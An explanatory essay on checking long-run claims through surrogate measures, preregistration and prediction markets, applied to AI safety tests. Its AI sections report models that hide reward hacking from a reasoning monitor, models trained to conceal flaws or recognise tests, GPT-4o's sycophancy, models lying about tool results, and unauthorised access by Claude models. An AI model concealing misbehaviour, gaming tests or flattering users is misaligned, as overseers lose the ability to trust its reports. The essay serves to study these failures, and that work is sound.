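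*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) reports a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years if a confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if not. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because the confirmatory data never appeared. Some of the withdrawals were foreseeable, since the odds were 4.6 times as high for indications whose first trial suggested only a small benefit, and about a quarter as high for drugs aimed at a particular genetic feature of the tumour. A large early effect and a well-understood mechanism both seem to make an early measurement a more trustworthy stand-in for the late outcome.

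The argument for early access is that patients also die while waiting for evidence. The pathway has brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner, and a patient with a year to live cannot wait three years for a trial to finish. Some patients knowingly accept the uncertainty, although others say they would rather wait. An industry-funded study estimated the gain in the United States at 263,000 years of life. It covered more than Medicare, but Naci and colleagues object that it left out 47% of the eligible approvals and counted survival benefits from non-randomised studies. Even on their lower estimate, the gain is large, and it came mostly from three approvals that a stricter regulator might have delayed. The pathway's value therefore depends on a few very good drugs, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones they will be.

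### Predicting the late outcome from several early ones

A single surrogate often misses part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. One is an experiment recent enough that only the early measurements are in. The other is an older set of records that contains both the early measurements and the late outcome, but need not say who received any treatment. The calculation has three steps:

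1. In the older records, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early measurements: h(s) = E[Y | S = s]. This is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate h for every person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average among untreated people from the average among treated people.

If the treatment was assigned at random, the estimated effect on the late outcome is

effect = E[h(S) | treated] − E[h(S) | untreated]

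Suppose the older records show that, with the other score held fixed, each extra point in mathematics goes with $100 more in later yearly earnings and each extra point in reading with $50. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two, the predicted effect on earnings is $500 a year. (The full method also adjusts for what people were like before the treatment.)

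The answer is right only if two further assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* means that the early measurements, taken together, satisfy Prentice's condition. *Comparability* means that the link between the early measurements and the late outcome is the same in the older records as in the experiment. As an example of when to worry about comparability, a World Bank blog post describes a job-training trial in Guatemala that takes the link between early and later employment from Mexican social security records. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone. Testing them requires data that record both the treatment and the late outcome.

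Athey and colleagues had long-term data for a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, one of the sites, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict that figure from the early quarters. They built the index from records at three other Californian sites. For comparison, they also calculated the simple average effect up to each date.

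| Quarters of data used | Simple average so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

*Estimated effect on employment, in percentage points. The true nine-year figure was 6.4.*

The simple average was far too high for years because the programme's effect faded. The index allowed for the fading and was close to correct after a year and a half.

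This is a good result, but the test was somewhat favourable. The early quarters were part of the nine-year average they were used to predict, whereas test scores, for example, are not part of later earnings. Someone working in 1990 would also not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. When Athey and colleagues tested the assumptions directly, surrogacy looked acceptable by six quarters but comparability failed, so the estimate was right even though one of its assumptions was false. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

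Later tests are fairly encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) built an index from early customer data. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, an index of early measurements underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably because those measurements missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

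Online platforms have much more experience with early measurements, since the large ones each run more than 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that changes rarely look good early and turn out bad later, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the results at two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results at two months.

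Content quality is one of the few areas where the exceptions cluster. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The workshop also concluded that every platform needs at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate, and that a surrogate learned from one kind of change can be badly wrong about another.

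### What have AI safety scores been checked against?

In AI, the "treatment" is a change in how a developer trains a model, the surrogate is a test score, and the late outcome is what the model does, or helps people do, once it is in use.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers. It usually stands in for the rate at which a model misbehaves with real users. The closest thing to a confirmatory trial here is OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour rates. But that test replayed real conversations, so its success does little to validate a benchmark of invented prompts. The same grading model also labelled both the test and the real-world answers, so the result shows that its labels in testing predict its labels in deployment, but not that those labels track harm. Similarly, when the FDA converted accelerated drug approvals to regular ones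 based on a second surrogate, this did not show that patients lived longer.

The case for refusal rates is weaker. They stand in for serious harm done with a model's help, which also depends on whether the answer was correct, whether the person could have found it elsewhere, and whether other safeguards were working. A refusal rate measured on the model alone would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors' chats. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of harmful answers against a larger set of answers, not against what people did with those answers. A model that refuses any request containing certain alarming words could also score very well without hindering an attacker who rephrases the request.

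Alignment tests look for deception, sabotage or power-seeking, and their scores stand in for how a model would behave if it had real opportunities to do damage. Nobody has been able to check these scores against a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, because there has not been one. Researchers can check whether a test finds flaws they have planted, and they can compare scores with the few real incidents, such as the unauthorised access by Claude models. This is very little evidence from which to build an index. Sigerson and colleagues point out that estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. AI developers have only a handful of model generations, each trained differently from the last.

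Selection makes it harder to check whether an early measurement predicts a late outcome. Platforms stop experiments early when the results look bad, so they have less evidence on whether their surrogates predict long-run harm than on whether they predict long-run benefit. Similarly, a developer that holds back models with poor alignment scores can compare scores with outcomes only among models that passed, because it never learns how the others would have behaved in use.

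Both of the index's assumptions are doubtful for alignment scores. Prentice's condition requires two models with the same score to behave equally well in use, however their developers trained them. This condition fails if one training method makes a model better at recognising tests. Comparability requires the link between score and behaviour in older, weaker models to hold in newer ones. This is close to the scaling claim itself, so it can hardly serve as evidence for that claim.

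### Training on the measure

Even a good surrogate can stop predicting the outcome once people optimise it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. Clickbait raises clicks without raising interest, so the old relationship no longer holds. An expert at the platform workshop described the same problem at a company that finds users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. The company could raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but there would be no reason to expect 60-day activity to rise as well.

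Training an AI model on a test for deception can strengthen either honesty or concealment, since both can raise the score. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of honesty after such training than before it, when few models had any other way to get one.

How much a pass tells us after retraining depends on whether the retraining removed the flaw or only taught the model to pass. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are unsafe and that a test flags 30 of them, along with some safe models. The developer retrains every flagged model until it passes. If retraining removes the flaw from all 30, only 20 unsafe models remain, or 2%. If it only teaches all 30 to pass, 50 remain and a pass is no evidence of safety. If it removes the flaw from 15 and teaches the other 15 to pass, 35 remain, or 3.5%. In that last case retraining made the models safer overall, and a developer might reasonably do it. But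 all 1,000 models now pass, so running the same test again cannot help find the 35 unsafe ones.

A measure can stop being useful once a model is trained against it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and was good at spotting plans to cheat. The researchers then used the second model's verdict in training, penalising reasoning that revealed such plans. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

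The tougher training against confessing in *AuditBench* had a similar effect on some models. But Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained those models to hide their flaws, so their result does not show how often ordinary training makes a measure unreliable.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release measured flattery. As in Facebook's clickbait experiment, people's immediate reactions were a poor guide to what was good for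 them, though here the problem became visible in days rather than years.

Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training. They might train on one set of tests and reserve another for the final check, preferably one that works in a different way. This helps only if they rarely act on the reserved results. A team that tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best reserved score has begun to optimise that score too, even if no version trained on it.

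## What does publishing a prediction in advance add?

A team that can look at twenty scores before choosing which to report will nearly always find a good one. Preregistration removes that choice. Researchers record a dated prediction and how they will score it before they see any results. They usually deposit the record with an independent registry so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A full plan fixes the hypothesis, the sample size, the outcome that counts, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test.

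A prediction about next year still takes a year to check if it is published in advance, but the result is better evidence.

### Why the date matters

Suppose researchers test a drug that does nothing and measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If they choose which outcome to report after seeing the results, they will have a success to report about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Having to name the outcome first reduces that to 5%.

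Suppose a reader initially gives the drug a 50% chance of working, and a working drug shows a benefit on the named outcome 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a success on an outcome named in advance raises the reader's probability that the drug works to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If the researchers could choose among 20 outcomes, a success raises the probability to at most 61%, even if a working drug always gives them a benefit to report.

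A report with a prediction published in advance could contain the same numbers as one written after the results were known. The publication date matters because readers can learn from it how the researchers arrived at their statement, and in particular whether they would have reported something else if this outcome had failed. A reader who already knew that the researchers would have made the same choices regardless of the results would learn nothing from the date.

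Tuning an analysis until it succeeds is called p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. People can do this without being dishonest, because having seen the data affects which analyses seem reasonable to them.

In safety testing, a developer usually hopes to find no problems, and can get that result by choosing mild prompts or stopping the search early. Registering a plan prevents the developer from making these choices after seeing results, but the planned test may still be weak. A developer could register a test with a detection power of 5%, pass it, and truthfully report that the prediction came true. A plan for a safety test should therefore include an estimate of the test's detection power.

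### The record in other fields

Large heart trials began to find benefits much less often around the time registration became compulsory. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

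In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The trials they list also differ in what they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes were on surrogate endpoints such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events. This difference can't fully explain the drop, because among the trials that measured such events, about half of the early ones succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

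Psychology journals have tried a stricter format, the registered report. The journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. But 96% is hard to believe as an unbiased success rate, because even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting each effect.

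Preregistration without the promise to publish has a weaker record. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. According to their working paper, results from registered trials did not differ meaningfully from those of unregistered trials. Only trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. The researchers concluded that registrations often lack a detailed analysis plan, and so hardly constrain what researchers do once they have the data.

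Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the 38 plans behind the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final version and seven because basics such as the sample size or the analysis were missing. Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis or in the rules for leaving out data. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, followed the plan or disclosed every departure.

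Many of these changes were probably harmless, and some may have improved the studies. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. But a reader who sees a badge and doesn't open the plan will overestimate how closely most of these studies followed their plans.

### When the assumptions behind a forecast turn out wrong

A forecast that takes decades to check usually rests on assumptions that have failed by then. A climate projection, for example, depends on both the physics in the model and a guess about future emissions. If the temperature differs from the projection, either could be wrong.

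Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two for 17 projections, the oldest from 1970. They compared temperatures directly, and then compared how strongly temperature responded to *forcing*, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. Their measure is

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

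where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose a model projected a forcing increase of 2 watts and a warming of 1°C, which gives an implied response of 1.85°C. If forcing actually rose by 1.5 watts and temperature by 0.75°C, the real response was also 1.85°C. The projection missed the temperature by a quarter of a degree because of its guess about emissions, and its physics was fine.

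Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with what happened on temperature alone, and 14 were consistent on the implied response. Five projections that had missed the temperature passed on the response, and one from 1970 that had matched the temperature failed. Several models of that period responded too strongly because they left out the heat that the oceans absorb. They also left out every cause of warming except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, so the errors roughly cancelled and the temperatures came out about right.

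Hausfather and colleagues could check old climate forecasts because the modellers had published their assumptions along with them. The check still falls short of preregistration, because Hausfather's team chose the scoring method decades later. The method is also unreliable when the assumed forcing differs greatly from the actual forcing, as in a 1988 scenario in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000.

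Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the general form of this split. If F is the forecast, A is what would have happened under the assumed conditions, and O is what did happen, then

F − O = (F − A) + (A − O)

The first bracket is the forecasting model's error, and the second is the error from wrong assumptions. Suppose a developer predicts 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, assuming that people will mostly use its AI for writing. They mostly use it for programming, and the rate is 12. If they had mostly used it for writing, the rate would have been 20. The forecast missed by only 2 because the forecasting model's error of −10 and the assumptions' error of +8 nearly cancelled. Howerton and Lessler would add the sizes of the two errors and report a total of 18.

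Nobody observes A. One remedy is to rerun the forecasting method with the conditions that actually occurred, but this relies on forecasters to ignore what they have since learned. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing in advance a simple substitute for the model that gives its forecast for any conditions. An AI developer could do this by registering a separate predicted rate for each main kind of use.

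### OpenAI's registered forecasts

The fullest attempt to preregister safety predictions for an AI model is the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, which has five steps. In the first two, the team replays old conversations with a new model. Third, it searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. Fourth, it adds any such kinds to its list, finalises the grading instructions and records how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast. Fifth, after release, the team grades real traffic in the same way and reports how good the forecast was.

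Replayed real conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real traffic.

Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour concerned harmful content, such as hate, sexual material, help with crime, or replies that feed a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. One of these forms of dishonesty was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

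For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses. It also registered a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the probability given to what happened. If a forecast gives a rate of p and graders find K cases in N replies, the score is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

and lower is better.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. It did not (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and three categories largely determined that average. Lies about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's prediction of 198. But for invented facts it predicted 127 when the actual rate was 322, and the old rate of 268 was much closer. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

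A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when successive models are alike. The simulation beat it in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer needs a forecast more when something is about to change, so the method may be more useful than the overall result suggests. However, the team did not register this split between categories as a hypothesis.

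The team also predicted that the simulation would beat estimates from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across nine categories of harmful content, the simulation scored better in six, and narrowly better on the registered test (p = 0.047).

The remaining hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. The search of real traffic found none. A misbehaviour at that threshold would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations sampled, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that is that the search retrospectively caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

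In the study's most impressive result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of harmful content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the usual tests. These were the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four of the 13 come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, where the simulation got all four right and the usual tests got two. The other nine come from earlier releases, whose outcomes were available when the team ran the simulation. Three of the usual tests' six misses were on extremism, where the old prompts had drawn no failures from any of the models and so gave no direction.

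### An amendment after release

The team registered its first forecasts in early March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. By its account, no member looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team kept the same categories, hypotheses, scoring rule and two-week period for measuring outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors. One had made the usual tests look worse than they were, and the other, a copying mistake in the old rate of invented facts, had made "no change" look worse.

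| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against the usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April, after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

*A small p-value is evidence that the simulation forecast better than the alternative.*

The amendment seems defensible as a test of the method, because the team could not have fitted the new forecasts to outcomes it had not seen. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the team had not seen them, since the company held the data. Both corrections also went against the team's own method, which is reassuring. But the team says that the final result against the usual tests does not count as confirmation, because the corrections came after the outcomes.

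Only the March forecasts were available in time to judge the release itself, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. Readers can see this only because the team registered its forecasts and published the results at every stage. Without the registration, the team could have reported only the April figure of 0.006.

The team also split its errors much as Hausfather and colleagues did. It had GPT-5.4 respond to real user conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real traffic. Because the conversations came from the model's own users, any difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the likely main cause, and its next registered forecast can test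 that fix.

Outsiders could also register forecasts. They have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but their forecasts may be less accurate without the developer's private data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasting exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data.

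### Registering a test for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. Experiments on AI models often lack this protection, because a researcher can try many versions of an experiment on a released model, then register the one that gave the result they wanted. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. Each extra version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas psychologists have to recruit and pay more people.

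Vaccaro proposes a registration template for such experiments. Researchers would record the exact version of the model, its settings, every prompt word for word, and how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. If another model grades the answers, they would record its version and instructions too. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is acceptable, but readers should know about it because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to work.

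Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop their analysis on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers cannot tune the analysis to that model because it does not exist when they register. At the pace of releases in the study, the average wait was only 14.5 days.

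They tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assumed none were. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The answer was about half the time. They ran 11 set-ups on 20 models and counted a false finding whenever the answer was at least three percentage points too high. Most false findings disappeared on the next model: 17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the part they had preregistered, six of seven disappeared.

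The diary result is less impressive than it sounds. With 100 diary pairs and a true rate of 50%, chance produces 53% or more about 31% of the time. Chance findings would therefore disappear on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the 73% the team observed. The protocol is still useful, because p-hacking often means picking lucky results. But it offers little protection against a prompt that misleads every model in the same direction, as a safety test would if all models recognised it as a test.

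AI research has been slow to adopt preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues did not require it, and that the 2020 and 2021 workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew few submissions. They want governments to demand higher standards. Researchers in other fields who have tried preregistration generally recommend it, but also report more stress and longer projects.

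### Which safety claims can a developer register?

A claim about how often a model misbehaves is well suited to preregistration. A developer can specify the misbehaviour, the grader, the measurement period and the predicted rate in advance. The prediction can also be checked soon, as OpenAI's measurement period ended three weeks after release. Promising to publish the comparison between the predicted and observed rates, whatever the result, would give the forecast some of the strength of a registered report.

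A developer can register the scaling claim only one generation at a time. The plan could state that a named training method will keep a certain failure below a certain rate in the next model that passes a set level of capability. A run of successes would be stronger evidence than the same record assembled afterwards, because the developer could not have left out the failures. But each success concerns a model only somewhat more capable than the last. If auditors catch a shrinking share of hidden failures, the predictions could keep appearing to come true while the models get worse. The plan should require auditors to look for planted flaws in each generation, so readers can see whether the share auditors catch is falling.

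No outcome would confirm the claim that a model has no hidden aim. A developer can still publish a plan for the search in advance, stating which tools the investigators will use, how long they will look, what will count as finding a hidden aim, and how often they expect to find aims deliberately planted in test models. The results on the test models would show how accurate that prediction was and how much weight to give a failure to find anything in the real model.

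The claim that catastrophic risk is low has no usable outcome either, because few people would accept waiting for a catastrophe to test it. A developer could instead register in advance what evidence would change its mind. If Anthropic had stated beforehand how many incidents, and of what severity, would lead it to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low", outsiders could have judged whether the change came late. A developer could also register narrower predictions, such as that no model will gain unauthorised access to an outside system within six months. If Anthropic had registered that prediction at the start of 2026 and fixed a date for searching its transcripts, it might have found the January case before August.

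## Can forecasters and prediction markets judge claims that resolve years from now?

A developer's registered forecast draws only on what the developer knows, and nobody loses money if it is wrong. A prediction market lets outsiders bet money on the same question by trading contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The price of a contract can be read as a probability. For example, a contract might cost 30 cents and pay $1 if a certain AI model breaks into an outside system by June. Anyone who thinks the probability is above 30% expects to profit by buying it, and their buying raises the price until nobody with money to spare thinks it is too low.

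### How the payments work

Many research markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so a trader need not find someone to trade with. It usually relies on the logarithmic scoring rule. A forecaster who gives an event the probability q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. All scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. (OpenAI's registered score for its misbehaviour forecasts was this rule with the sign reversed, averaged over replies.)

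A forecaster who believes that an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects to score

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61

Saying 90% lowers the expected score to −0.76, and saying 50% lowers it to −0.69. No report does better than the honest one.

To turn this into a market, the organiser pays each trader for the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Suppose the market stands at 50%, a trader moves it to 70%, and each point of score is worth $100. The trader gains $33.65 if the event happens, since ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.3365, and loses $51.08 if it does not. If the true probability is 70%, the trader gains $8.23 on average. Because each payment starts from the previous forecast, the payments add up to the difference between the last forecast's score and the first one's. An organiser who opens the market at 50% can therefore lose at most about $69, however many people trade.

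### Markets on whether studies replicate

The best evidence on how prediction markets judge scientific claims comes from bets on replications, in which a new team repeats a published study to see whether it finds the same effect. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on 44 psychology studies whose replications were due within about two months. Each researcher received $100 to trade with for two weeks and could not bet on a replication they were helping to run.

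The market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 (71%) of the 41 replications completed in time for the paper. A survey of the participants before trading was right on 23 of 40 (58%). Dreber and colleagues compare the market with a coin toss, which is a somewhat easier standard to beat than predicting failure every time. Always predicting failure would have been right on 25 of the 41 (61%), although nobody knew beforehand that most of the studies would fail.

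Later projects found similar accuracy. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of Dreber and colleagues with those of three later projects, 103 findings in all. The markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%. Traders were too optimistic: their average price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. Markets were right on 73%, and structured group discussion on 68%. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), market prices for 28 classic studies had a correlation of only 0.43 with the outcomes, and the researchers concluded that running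 a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

These questions suit a market unusually well because the outcome is clear, the traders know the field, and the answer usually comes soon. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a market on another set of psychology replications that took far longer than planned. The organisers eventually paid everyone according to the final prices. No participant objected, but they had all traded believing that real results would decide their pay.

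If checking claims is expensive rather than slow, an organiser can run markets on many claims and check only a few, which Dreber and colleagues suggest choosing at random after trading closes. Forecasters still do best by forecasting honestly, as long as every claim has some chance of being checked. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested a variant in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. In their study, 162 social scientists traded on 41 studies, and the prices helped to determine which ones to replicate.

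A regulator could do something similar with claims that models have no hidden aims. It could open markets on fifty models and pay for a deep audit of five. Traders would then be forecasting what the audit finds, so if the audit detects only half of hidden aims, a well-informed price for a model that certainly has one would be about 50 cents on the dollar.

### What ten years do to a price

A long wait makes prices misleading, even if every trader is well informed. Money that earns 5% a year grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, in ten years. A contract that pays $1 in ten years on a 10% event is therefore worth

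0.10 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.061

today. Someone who read that price as a probability would conclude that the event had a 6% chance.

A reader cannot reliably correct for this, because prices need not settle at 6.1 cents. Most traders who think a price is too high have to bet against the event, and the exchange makes them put up the rest of the dollar. If the contract costs 30 cents, betting against it costs 70 cents. To someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance, the opposing bet is worth only 0.90 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or 55.3 cents, so it is worth buying only when the contract costs more than 44.7 cents. At any price between 6.1 and 44.7 cents, a trader who shares that estimate and doesn't already hold a position does best to keep the money in the bank. For a contract that pays in one month, the range is only about 10.0 to 10.4 cents.

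The exchange can narrow the range by investing the stakes and paying the interest to the winners. If the stakes earn the same 5%, the contract is worth 10 cents again and the range disappears. Traders still have little reason to correct small errors. If the price is 12 cents and the right price is 10, a trader can pay 88 cents for the opposite bet, which is worth 90. That 2.3% gain is attractive over two months, but over ten years it adds only about 0.2% a year to the interest. An organiser could subsidise the market to make research worthwhile, and traders can sell early if others come to agree with them. But a trader who plans to sell early is partly forecasting other traders' opinions.

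Paying interest does not help with bets on catastrophe. Lehmann points out that forecasters have no use for money that arrives after a global catastrophe, so they care only about their score if no catastrophe happens. Under the logarithmic rule, that score is ln(1 − q), where q is the reported probability of catastrophe. The score is highest at q = 0, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% does best to report zero. Markets have the same problem, because nobody gains from holding a contract that pays only after a catastrophe.

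Two people who disagree can get around this by reversing the order of payment. Suppose one puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 1% and the other at 20%, and both can earn 5% on their savings. The sceptic pays the worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays a larger sum in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. Any repayment between about $165 and $203 looks like a good deal to both. But the sceptic has to trust that the other person will still be able and willing to pay, which makes such bets hard to run between strangers on a public exchange.

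### A tournament on long-run risks

A forecasting tournament can avoid some of these problems by paying people for their forecasts on questions that resolve early and recording their forecasts on those that resolve late. The largest such tournament on global catastrophe was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

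If forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions agreed about the long run, that would be some reason to believe them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One was a gold-medal score by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

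Across all the resolved questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI results are also not independent, since anyone who underestimated the pace of AI in general would have missed them all.

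Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. OpenAI's simulation also had difficulty beating a forecast of no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change forecast but not the trend forecast.

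Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. Good forecasters were on both sides of the argument about extinction, so their track records could not settle it. The result might change as more questions resolve in 2030, because 38 questions over three years are a limited test of skill. Even then, skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting whether a system much more capable than people will stay under control.

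Long-run forecasts may also depend on how organisers ask for them. A reader of the tournament announcement noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking in probabilities.

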